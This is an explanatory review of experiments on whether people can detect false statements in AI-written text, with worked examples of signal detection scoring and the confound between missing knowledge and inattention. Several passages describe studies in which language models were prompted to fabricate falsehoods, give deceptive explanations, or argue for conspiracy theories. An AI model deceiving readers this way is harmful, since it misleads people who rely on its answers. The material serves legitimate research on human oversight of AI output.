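# Can people detect falsehoods in AI text? Study designs and the problem of what participants know

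## What it takes to notice a false statement, and how noticing is scored

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. A model can give the wrong year for a treaty or the wrong dose for a drug in the same assured tone as a correct statement. People rely on this text for schoolwork, health questions and office work, often without checking it, so psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments to test whether readers notice the errors. Participants usually read statements by an AI and judge whether each one is true, and in many of these experiments they do badly.

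Participants may score badly for at least two reasons. They may not have known the fact that would have exposed the error, or they may have known it but not used it, perhaps because they were skimming or because the sentence sounded right. Anyone trying to help readers needs to know which reason applies, since a reminder to pay attention does not help someone who never knew the fact.

Falsehood detection means judging whether a statement is true or false. Item-level knowledge is whether a participant knows the particular fact that makes a statement true or false. It is much narrower than expertise. For example, a retired nurse may know a lot about medicine and still not know the maximum dose of the drug in the sentence she is reading.

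### Truth and authorship

Related studies ask people whether a person or an AI wrote a text. These studies test how well people judge authorship, but readers easily mistake their results for results about detecting falsehoods.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran a set of such experiments with 4,600 participants. The texts were self-descriptions like those on Airbnb, dating sites and freelance work platforms. In the three main experiments, real users had written half of the profiles, and GPT-2 or GPT-3, language models now several generations old, had written the other half. Participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Neither a bonus for getting at least 9 of 12 profiles right nor feedback after every profile improved their accuracy. Participants agreed with one another slightly more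 than chance would produce because they shared some bad rules of thumb. For example, they took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, although the human profiles contained more of them.

These results don't bear on falsehood detection, because nobody asked the participants whether the profiles were true. Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a profile doesn't settle that question, since a human host can lie about speaking four languages and a machine can write an accurate profile if someone supplies the details. Asking wouldn't have helped, because the profiles described strangers and no participant could have had item-level knowledge about them.

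Newer studies of authorship have less uniform results. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a series of Turing-style tests, human interrogators told human answers from AI answers at better than chance, but their performance differed markedly between the GPT-4 and GPT-5 tests. Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), who rated how likely social media posts were to come from an AI, did best with posts that combined text and images and worst with AI-generated text. These studies measure the ability to recognize AI authorship, which is different from the ability to notice a false statement.

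One study found no sign that recognising AI text helps readers notice its errors. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 students in Lublin one of three GPT-4 dialogues about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one was moderately pseudoscientific (exercise "detoxifies the brain"), and one was strongly pseudoscientific (muscles produce electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways). On a seven-point scale, the students gave the accurate dialogue a mean credibility of 5.30, compared with 3.73 for the moderately pseudoscientific one and 3.36 for the strongly pseudoscientific one. Afterwards they said who they thought had produced the dialogue. Those who correctly said that an AI was involved had given a mean credibility of 4.11, and those who thought that two humans were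 talking had given 4.18. So readers responded to the content, and their beliefs about the source made no visible difference. The sample is small enough to hide a weak link, and because each condition used only one dialogue, the credibility gap may partly reflect those particular dialogues.

Some experiments ask participants to sort texts into "real" and "fake", which mixes up who wrote a text with whether it is true. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) object in *Can Humans Tell?* that such a task treats a machine's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation. Their platform collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, with one slider for source (machine or human) and another for authenticity (fake or legitimate). The source ratings did not separate machine text from human text. This finding is about authorship, and it is weaker than it sounds because about 98% of the texts came from machines,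 which left few human texts for comparison. The paper also plots the authenticity ratings by who wrote the text rather than by whether it was true, so even a study that asks about source and authenticity separately can reveal little about whether people notice falsehoods.

### How a reader can catch an error

Suppose an AI-written paragraph contains the sentence "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". A reader who knows that the Pacific is larger can reject the sentence at once, if they recall that fact while reading. Readers can also conclude that the sentence is false in other ways.

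A reader who knows no geography can still spot a contradiction, for example if an earlier sentence gave the Pacific a larger area. But a contradiction shows only that one of two sentences is false, not which one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate, from an AI's explanation of its answer, how likely the answer was to be correct. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the AI has to name the quantity that they then share. One explanation, which the researchers had instructed GPT-3.5 to write in a doubtful tone, first questions the answer "velocity" on the grounds that the carts may be moving in different directions, then concludes that they do have the same velocity. A careful reader would notice the contradiction and might well reject the answer, even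 though it is right.

Readers also go by surface cues such as length, tone, hedging and technical vocabulary. Participants in the same experiments were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when they saw only the answer and a short statement of confidence. Hedging can be a good cue if a model hedges when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence (the probability the model assigned to its answer). In this subset, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the default explanations. They did so without knowing more of the facts, as their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

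Finally, a reader can look the matter up. Researchers call judging from memory alone "closed-book" and judging with a source text or search engine "open-book". Steyvers and colleagues told participants in their short-answer experiments not to look anything up. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants used the original document, three retrieved passages or an AI-written justification to check facts that an AI had extracted from science news. An open-book score depends on searching and reading at least as much as on memory.

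An experimenter who records only the verdict, "true" or "false", cannot tell how a participant reached it. A correct "false" may come from knowledge, from a lucky cue or from a habit of doubting everything. Scoring methods can account for the habit of doubting, but they cannot separate knowledge from a lucky cue.

### Hits, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

Researchers score a judgement by comparing it with a gold label, the verdict they treat as correct, although it can be wrong. The hit rate is the share of false statements that participants call false, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true statements that they call false. The base rate here is the share of statements in the set that are false.

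Accuracy, the plain percentage of correct judgements, blends all three:

accuracy = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A participant who catches errors can score lower on overall accuracy than one who accepts every answer. If 90% of an AI's answers are right, a participant who accepts them all without reading them scores 90%. A participant who catches half of the errors but wrongly doubts one in ten true answers scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 86%.

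In real experiments, researchers usually choose the base rate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, 30% of the AI's answers were wrong on average, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored about 70%. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover a range of model confidence, and on the resulting sets GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and Google's PaLM 2 50%. Participant accuracy of 65% would therefore be worse than accepting every answer in the first study but better in the second.

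Reporting the hit rate alone does not solve the problem. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, illustrates why with a memory test in which participants say which words appeared on an earlier list. One participant has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Another has a slightly higher hit rate, 0.75, but a false-alarm rate of 0.24. A third says "old" to every word, so both rates are 1.00, and has shown no memory at all. Similarly, a participant who calls every statement false catches every error without showing any ability to tell false statements from true ones.

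### Sensitivity and response bias

A hit rate reflects both sensitivity and response bias, which signal detection theory separates. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues) explains how the theory applies to judgements of truth. Every statement seems more or less false to the reader. False statements seem more false on average than true ones, but the two distributions overlap. The reader picks a threshold and calls everything beyond it false. Sensitivity is the distance between the two distributions, and response bias is where the reader puts the threshold.

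The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) about −0.84. A d′ of zero means that the participant calls true and false statements false equally often. A hit rate of 0.99 with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 gives 4.65. Perfect scores would make d′ infinite, so analysts nudge proportions of 0 and 1 slightly inwards before they calculate. The matching measure of response bias is

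c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

With a hit defined as calling a false statement false, a positive c means a tendency to believe and a negative c a tendency to doubt. (Batailler and colleagues define a hit the other way round, as calling real news real. That leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c.)

Two invented readers show why the separation matters.

| | Trusting reader | Doubting reader |
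|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Response bias, c | 1.24 | −0.45 |
| Accuracy if 10% of statements are false | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Accuracy if 50% of statements are false | 57.5% | 64% |

The doubting reader catches four times as many errors as the trusting reader but is no better at telling true statements from false ones. The trusting reader's accuracy is much higher than the doubting reader's in one experiment and lower in the other, only because the experiments use different mixes of true and false statements.

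Biases of this kind are common. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments* reviews research suggesting that people tend to believe what others tell them by default, though there are reasons to think this does not carry over to news. Loth and colleagues found a cluster of "Believers", whose trust was high throughout, and a cluster of "Skeptics", whose trust was low throughout. After about 30 texts, their participants drifted towards answering "fake". Hit rates alone could make that drift look like growing skill, but overall accuracy was falling. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats the tendency to accept whatever agrees with one's own views as a further factor, separate from sensitivity and the overall threshold. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker,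 2024) applies the same framework to people whose job is to catch an AI system's inaccurate outputs.

A bias towards belief can be reasonable. Readers should want stronger evidence before calling a statement false if one statement in ten is false than if half are. Probability theory gives the size of the adjustment. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests language models as judges of authorship, calculates that a judge who is told that 80% of the texts are by AI, instead of 20%, should raise the odds on every text by a factor of 16. For falsehoods, going from a base rate of 10% to one of 50% should multiply the odds that any statement is false by nine. Participants who have learned from daily use that chatbots are mostly right may bring that expectation into an experiment where half the statements are wrong. They will then miss many errors for a reason that has little to do with their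 ability to detect them.

### Ratings and the AUC

Many studies collect ratings of credibility or confidence instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The difference between the mean rating of true statements and the mean rating of false ones is a poor summary of these ratings, because it depends on how people use the scale as well as how well they tell true from false. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show this with a model of people rating news from 1 to 7, in which the ability to tell true from false stays constant and only the use of the scale varies. The difference in means is 0.997 when people spread their ratings over the whole scale and 2.180 when they answer mostly with 1s and 7s. An intervention could therefore appear to improve discernment when it only made people's ratings more extreme.

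Higham and colleagues recommend the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a researcher treats each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off between "true" and "false", calculates the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each cut-off, and plots one rate against the other. Chance performance gives a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it, and better discrimination raises the curve, bringing the area closer to 1. In their model, the AUC varied by only 0.019 across three ways of using the scale, while the difference in means varied by 1.183.

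Steyvers and colleagues define the AUC as the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more credible than a randomly chosen incorrect one. In their first experiment, which used the models' default explanations, participants' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The AUC for the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, was between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. If the underlying distributions are normal and equally wide, d′ equals √2 × z(AUC), so the participants' figures correspond to a d′ of a little over 0.3 and the models' to roughly 0.95 or more.

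An unequal number of true and false statements distorts accuracy but not the hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ or AUC, because these measures use rates calculated separately for true and false statements. The mix may still shift a reader's threshold, so d′ and AUC are easier to compare between studies than the hit rate. In *A Signal Detection Theory Approach to Predicting Immunity*, 372 US adults sorted 17 true and 17 false headlines about COVID-19 vaccines. They correctly classified about 8 in 10 of the false headlines and 7 in 10 of the true ones, and those rounded rates give a d′ of about 1.4. Their AUC was 0.861, so an AUC of 0.59 is very low by comparison.

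### Ignorance and inattention in the same score

Signal detection measures such as AUC remove the effect of a general tendency to believe or doubt, but not the effect of what participants know. An AUC of 0.59 therefore does not establish that people are poor at detecting falsehoods, as a simple model shows.

Let k be the share of statements whose relevant fact a participant knows. Let u be the chance that the participant uses that knowledge when it is there to use. In all other cases the participant guesses, and says "false" with probability g. A false statement then gets caught either because the participant knew the fact and used it, with probability ku, or by a guess:

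hit rate = ku + (1 − ku)g

Suppose two groups both have g = 0.4. Members of group A know 30% of the relevant facts and use what they know 70% of the time. Members of group B know 70% of the facts and use what they know 30% of the time. In both groups ku is 0.21, so the hit rate is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.4 = 0.526.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of facts known, k | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance of using a known fact, u | 0.7 | 0.3 |
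| Hit rate, all false statements | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Hit rate, statements whose fact the participant knew | 82% | 58% |
| Hit rate, statements whose fact the participant did not know | 40% | 40% |

Group A, whose members are alert but lack the relevant knowledge, has exactly the same pooled hit rate as Group B, whose members are well informed but barely paying attention.

Neither d′ nor the AUC can separate k from u. If knowledge works the same way for true statements, so that a participant who knows and uses the fact never raises a false alarm, the false-alarm rate is (1 − ku)g. That is 0.316 in both groups, and d′ is 0.54 in both. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives ku, which can then be used to find g. No other formula would do better with pooled data, because k and u enter every pooled quantity only as a product. More participants and statements would only make the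 estimate of that product more precise.

Both groups would also have an AUC of about 0.6 on yes-or-no verdicts, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found. Their participants probably knew little, like group A, but the AUC alone doesn't show this, because well-informed participants who were not trying could have produced the same AUC. The evidence comes from the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also chose their own answer after seeing the AI's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those same questions. People who knew the material would have done better than the AI on the questions where they overruled it.

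The groups differ in their conditional detection rate, which is the share of false statements caught among those whose relevant fact the participant knew. It is 82% for group A and 58% for group B. To compute it, a researcher needs a knowledge check, a test before or after the main task of whether participants know the relevant facts, and such checks have flaws of their own. The conditional rate also includes some lucky guesses, since a participant who fails to use a known fact may still guess right. If the guessing rate g is the same for all statements, it equals the detection rate on statements whose facts the participant did not know, and u is (conditional rate − g) / (1 − g). For group A that is (0.82 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.7, and for group B (0.58 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.3.

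If a warning made everyone use everything they know, setting u to 1, group A's hit rate would rise from 53% to 58% and group B's would rise to 82%. An experimenter who tested the warning on people like group A might conclude that warnings hardly work, when the participants had almost no unused knowledge to apply.

The model is an illustration, and real readers will depart from it. It treats knowledge as all or nothing. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* describes a similar model of recognition memory, the two-high-threshold model, in which a person either detects an item or has no information about it and guesses. Our model leaves out contradictions and surface cues, which can make a person without the relevant knowledge more likely to say "false" to false statements than to true ones. It also leaves out misconceptions. Someone who firmly believes that the Atlantic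 is the largest ocean will not guess "false" 40% of the time. A reader who skims may also accept more statements than one who reads closely but doesn't know whether they are true, in which case using a single g for both is wrong and makes the estimate of u inaccurate.

Such assumptions can change what researchers conclude from an experiment. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, examined two models of this family, which Fazio and colleagues (2015) had built in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* to explain why people are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before. In one model, repetition sways only people who lack the relevant knowledge. In the other, people who have the knowledge may fail to use it because the statement feels familiar. In three experiments that varied the share of true statements, Schmidt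 and Heck found support for the idea that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false. However, they could not reject the rival account once they allowed participants' knowledge to differ between the true and the false statements. A researcher who wants to know whether people ignored what they knew therefore has to measure their knowledge of the facts behind the false statements, rather than infer it from how well they did on the true ones.

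## Lay readers judging AI statements from memory

Most experiments on AI falsehoods do not measure what participants know. In the most common design, researchers recruit adults online, show them a dozen or two short statements, and ask them to judge how accurate each one is without consulting any sources. This design is cheap and works well for comparing two kinds of text or two sets of instructions. The scores are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on which statements the researchers picked.

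### True and false tweets

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people to judge tweets by GPT-3 and by real Twitter users. The respondents came through Facebook adverts in late 2022, mostly from English-speaking countries. The tweets covered 11 subjects that attract misinformation, among them climate change, vaccines and autism, homeopathy for cancer, and the flat Earth. For each subject the researchers chose five true and five false tweets by GPT-3 and as many by people, which made 220. Each respondent saw one tweet per subject and said whether it was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it. (On authorship they did no better than chance.)

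The paper's "disinformation recognition score" is the share of correct verdicts, so a score of 0.89 for GPT-3's false tweets means respondents called 89% of them false. For false tweets the score is the hit rate, and for true tweets it is one minus the false-alarm rate. The two scores are enough to calculate sensitivity and response bias.

| | Tweets by GPT-3 | Tweets by people |
|---|---|---|
| False tweets recognised as false | 0.89 | 0.92 |
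| True tweets recognised as true | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.22 | 1.99 |
| Response bias, c | −0.12 | −0.41 |

Spitale and colleagues conclude from the first row that GPT-3 can write more compelling disinformation than people do. Respondents believed 11% of its false tweets and 8% of the false tweets written by people. But they also believed more of GPT-3's true tweets. They were more inclined to believe its tweets in general, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, its text was easier to read. If anything, they were slightly better at telling true from false with GPT-3's tweets than with human ones.

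The gap of 0.03 is probably real for these tweets. It is statistically significant (p = 0.0032), and a pilot survey found a gap of the same size (0.86 versus 0.89). The researchers caution that a large sample makes small differences significant, but they think this one matters because small effects add up over many posts.

However, a large sample of people does not make up for a small sample of tweets. The comparison used 55 false tweets by GPT-3 and 55 by people, and about 35 respondents judged each one. If recognition varied from tweet to tweet with a standard deviation of 0.1, two random sets of 55 tweets from the same source would typically differ by about 0.02, and a gap of 0.03 would not be unusual.

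The supplement to the preprint supports this worry. When Spitale and colleagues averaged the scores by tweet instead of by respondent, the difference between GPT-3's tweets and human ones, true and false together, was no longer significant. The gap between GPT-3's false tweets and human false tweets also changes direction with the subject. On six of the 11 subjects, including climate change, vaccines and autism, and the flat Earth, respondents recognised GPT-3's false tweets better than its true tweets or either kind of human tweet. On masks and on antibiotics, they recognised them worst. The false tweets that respondents most often accepted included two almost identical warnings that a mask "may give you a false sense of security", a claim that is much less plainly false than the claim that the Earth is flat.

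However, an experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues, cited in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025), found that readers judged AI-written fake news less accurate than human-written fake news. The 0.03 figure is therefore evidence about these tweets, but hardly about AI-written falsehoods in general.

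The high scores are also weak evidence of how well people detect errors on subjects they have no prior view on. By late 2022 most adults had heard the official position on vaccines, masks and 5G many times. Someone who knows that position can judge almost any tweet on the subject by whether it agrees. Some of the false tweets were also obviously false, such as GPT-3's "The earth is flat because it's easier to draw that way!" Respondents with more education scored slightly higher, but the survey did not test what respondents already knew, so it can't show which of the tweets they misjudged depended on facts they knew.

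### Answers with invented details

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, got much lower scores from a similar design. Their 419 US participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. Each participant read 18 questions with answers by GPT-3.5. Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor falsehood and six a major one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. The researchers left out polarising and obscure subjects, which left 54 questions. Each question had all three kinds of answer, and different participants saw different ones, so that differences between questions would not be mistaken for differences between kinds of answer.

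Participants rated each answer from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"), with 3 for "unsure". The researchers counted a false answer as caught if the participant rated it 1 or 2. For about half of the participants, every answer appeared beside a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor falsehoods called inaccurate | 25.3% | 31.8% |
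| Major falsehoods called inaccurate | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Genuine answers called inaccurate | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| d′ for minor falsehoods | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| d′ for major falsehoods | 1.32 | 1.59 |

Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues called 25.3% of answers with a minor falsehood inaccurate, compared with 8.6% of genuine answers, so they could partly tell the two apart even in the hardest condition. Nahar and colleagues describe the scores without a warning as near or below chance, which they put at 40% because two of the five ratings count as correct. Someone picking ratings at random would score 40%, but these participants leaned heavily towards belief, so a better baseline is how often they rejected true answers.

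Participants may not have needed to know the facts to tell the genuine answers from the false ones. To produce the false versions, the researchers told GPT-3.5 that it was playing a game, gave it the genuine answer and asked it to work in fabrications. For minor falsehoods, they suggested changing small details or "adding an exciting twist". In one genuine answer, the sun is white. In the minor version it is, "surprisingly", a pale violet, and in the major version it is a brilliant neon green, which space agencies are supposedly keeping secret. A reader can reject the neon green sun without knowing any astronomy, and the word "surprisingly" in the minor version may make a reader suspicious before the colour is mentioned.

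The genuine answer about Napoleon's height gives 1.69 metres, the minor falsehood 1.63 and the major falsehood 2.18. Anyone with a vague idea of Napoleon can reject 2.18 metres. To reject 1.63, a reader must know his height to within a few centimetres and resist the popular belief that he was unusually short, which the minor falsehood repeats. Few people could do this from memory, however carefully they read.

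After the task, participants chose from a list their reasons for judging answers false. The most common were unverifiable claims (71%), logical errors (58%) and a lack of common sense (58%). A reader can judge an answer false for any of these reasons without knowing the correct answer. The detection rates therefore depend on both participants' knowledge and their reactions to tone and absurdity, and the balance between the two varies by question.

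### What the warning did

The comparison between the two groups is more reliable because the researchers randomly chose which participants saw the warning, so the groups should have known about the same amount. The warning raised the hit rate by 6.5 percentage points for minor falsehoods and by 9 points for major ones, while participants judged genuine answers no more harshly. A warning that only made people more doubtful would have raised false alarms as well. Nahar and colleagues mention earlier research in which warnings did lower trust in genuine news.

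For major falsehoods, about half of the rise in detection came from a drop in "unsure" ratings, from 24.3% to 19.9%. The rest came from fewer participants believing the answer. The effect size was small, and the warning did not make people less likely to "like" or share a false answer.

The warning contained no facts about the sun or Napoleon, so it could not have given participants knowledge they lacked. It may have led them to use knowledge they would otherwise not have used, or made them quicker to act on an odd tone, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Nahar and colleagues considered asking participants whether they knew the answers but decided against it because the question would have made both groups more wary and weakened the effect of the warning. They also suggest that the warning may have worked because people on Prolific are relatively well educated,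 since motivation does little for readers who lack the ability or knowledge to detect falsehoods. If so, the same warning could be less effective for the general public.

### Judging without the fact

Readers who do not know whether a statement is true would do best to suspend judgement or look it up, but many experiments force them to give a verdict. *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?* (Buchanan and Hickman, 2023) instead let participants trust a statement, distrust it, or fact-check it at a cost. Participants who knew whether a person or ChatGPT had written the statements were equally sceptical of both, and fact-checked more often than participants who had to guess the author. A true-or-false design would have recorded their caution as a mixture of hits and false alarms.

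Without that option, readers rely on how the text looks. Steyvers and colleagues found that length is one such cue, and citations are another. Participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not increase trust any further. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, which suggests that some of them looked at what was cited. The experiment measured trust, so it does not show whether citations helped anyone spot a false answer.

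*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found that the format of false medical information changed how credible it seemed. Experience with technology did not protect readers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators score answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency, tidy structure and plausible-looking citations, and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. They also tended to confuse correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency.

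People's own accounts are consistent with this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across false output from a language model, and more than half of them named poor content quality as the main sign. But people can report only the errors they noticed, and they would be more likely to miss well-written ones.

Cues like these help only when they accompany falsehoods. They did in Nahar and colleagues' experiment because the instructions to GPT-3.5 built them in. There is no reason to expect a chatbot that gets a date wrong by accident to add "surprisingly". Rządeczka and colleagues controlled style more carefully, matching their three health dialogues for length and format, so the accurate one's higher credibility probably came from its content. Students who scored higher on intellectual humility, meaning they acknowledged the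 limits of their health knowledge, gave the pseudoscientific dialogues lower ratings (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46) but rated the accurate one no differently (−0.04). These correlations are imprecise because there were only 33 students per dialogue. If they hold up, knowing that they might be wrong gives readers some protection even when they don't know the relevant fact.

Readers who miss an error in AI-generated text show little sign of partly noticing it. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read such text. Responses to false and correct words differed only when the reader recognised the falsehood. The researchers say the underlying processes may depend on whether the reader has the relevant knowledge, but they did not vary this.

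### Teaching people the tricks of misinformation

Readers who rely on cues may be able to learn better ones. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on claims about recent events in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. They then wrote a briefing on how common each group is and which ones tend to occur together. The full version included a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

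In July 2026, 749 US adults read one of four briefings or none, then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale of 1 to 7. GPT-4o wrote the 13 false claims, and the seven true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The main measure was the mean rating of true claims minus the mean rating of false ones.

The full briefing widened this difference by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). A secondary measure, the AUC, rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was just significant before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.047). This is some evidence that the briefing helped, since the AUC is the sounder measure of discernment. Belief in true claims was nearly the same in all five groups, so the briefing did not make people cynical. Simply asking people to consider accuracy did not detectably help.

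The full briefing widened the difference by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about topics participants called unfamiliar, and by 0.04 points on claims about familiar topics. The researchers had planned this test in advance, and the effect clearly depended on familiarity (p = 0.0004). This is plausible, since people who know little about a topic have little besides cues to judge by.

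Being familiar with a topic doesn't mean knowing whether a particular statement about it is true, though, and participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced the rating. Of those assigned to the two strategy briefings, 15% dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so those who finished may have been more motivated. Guo and colleagues report that the estimated effect is still positive but imprecise when they allow for this difference.

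The true and false claims also differed in origin, because an AI wrote every false claim and every true one came from a published source. The researchers matched the claims for length, but GPT-4o may have used the catalogued strategies more often than a news agency does. If so, a briefing on persuasion would help readers more in this study than against false claims written in a sober, factual tone.

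Guo and colleagues also ran the test with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, answering in the role of 50 survey respondents. The full briefing widened the model's true-false difference by 1.29 points, more than five times the estimate for real people. These figures describe how a language model responds to instructions and are not evidence about human readers. Anyone relying on the simulation alone would have greatly overestimated the briefing's effect on people.

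### Why the scores vary so much

Newer studies have not established a typical level of performance. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged AI-written news from models that included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They correctly judged 75.1% of the fake items and 65.8% of the legitimate ones. Together with the earlier results (only those without a warning, for the GPT-3.5 answers), this makes four quite different results for lay readers.

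| Material | False items called false | True items called false | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's tweets on well-known controversies | 89% | 16% | 2.2 |
| AI-written news | 75% | 34% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5's answers, major falsehoods | 48% | 9% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5's answers, minor falsehoods | 25% | 9% | 0.7 |

The last two rows of the table come from the same people, who judged both kinds of answer within about 13 minutes. Their sensitivity was almost twice as high for major falsehoods as for minor ones, and only the size of the fabrication had changed. An experimenter could therefore have got a higher or lower result by choosing different falsehoods, so the table isn't evidence of a decline in human ability or of progress in machine deception. The response scale also affects the results, since an "unsure" option removes guesses that a forced choice would count as hits or false alarms.

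None of these texts came from a current model. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used several frontier models, but to study persuasion. The models argued for or against conspiracy theories in conversation, and the researchers measured how much participants' beliefs changed. They found no consistent advantage for the truth on average, and participants rated the AI that promoted a conspiracy as more informative than the one that debunked it. These results are a reason not to assume that people will notice falsehoods, but they don't provide a detection rate, because the researchers didn't ask participants to judge whether individual statements were true.

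The design works best with random assignment. If readers are randomly assigned to see a warning or not, the two groups should have similar knowledge on average, so the difference in their scores measures the warning's effect on those readers and statements. Comparisons between AI and human texts work in much the same way if there are enough texts of each kind. Random assignment does not remove the influence of prior knowledge from the scores themselves, and limited evidence suggests that this influence matters. Loth and colleagues found that participants who rated their own expertise higher tended to judge more accurately (r = 0.35), though self-rated expertise is not a test of knowledge.

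Estimating a general detection rate would also require a representative sample of the errors that AI systems make in ordinary use. Spitale et al., Nahar et al. and Guo et al. all asked a model to write falsehoods. Steyvers et al. used errors that models had made on their own, and found lower sensitivity than any of these three studies.

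## Studies that measure what participants know

Some studies of AI falsehoods record what participants know, but most of them do not use the test that memory researchers use, in which people answer a plain question about each fact. Instead, researchers ask participants to rate their own knowledge, have them answer the question that the AI answered, or ask someone who has not read the AI's explanation to judge its answer. Self-ratings are the easiest of these measures to collect and the least informative.

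### Asking people how much they know

Many people believe that knowing a subject protects them from being misled about it. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants thought they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on familiar subjects. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected data relevant to this belief from 1,192 people in the United States for *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024).

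Each participant read 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, and rated each one from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). About half the statements were true. An AI system then labeled the statement true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half the participants saw only this label, while the rest also saw an explanation by GPT-3. Half of the feedback was deceptive, labeling true statements false and false ones true. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour. Participants also rated their knowledge of each statement's topic from 1 to 5.

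The coefficients of the researchers' regression imply these average final ratings for headlines:

| Feedback from the AI | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

After reading deceptive explanations, participants believed false headlines slightly more than true ones. Deceptive verdicts also misled people about trivia, but adding an explanation made no detectable difference.

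In a study by Danry and colleagues, participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly less than others did, but adding explanations to deceptive verdicts removed most of that difference. Summing the relevant coefficients shows that participants whose self-rated knowledge was one standard deviation higher believed false headlines 0.11 points less after an honest verdict without an explanation, 0.16 points less after a deceptive verdict without an explanation, and 0.05 points less after a deceptive verdict with one. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable might be even more susceptible to false headlines with deceptive explanations, based on an interaction coefficient of 0.18 (p = 0.02). That coefficient measures only how much the link between knowledge and belief changes when a deceptive verdict comes with an explanation.

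Participants who rated their knowledge higher also remained better at telling true headlines from false ones. Each additional standard deviation of self-rated knowledge widened the gap between ratings of true and false headlines by 0.44 points after honest verdicts without explanations, and by 0.26 points after deceptive explanations.

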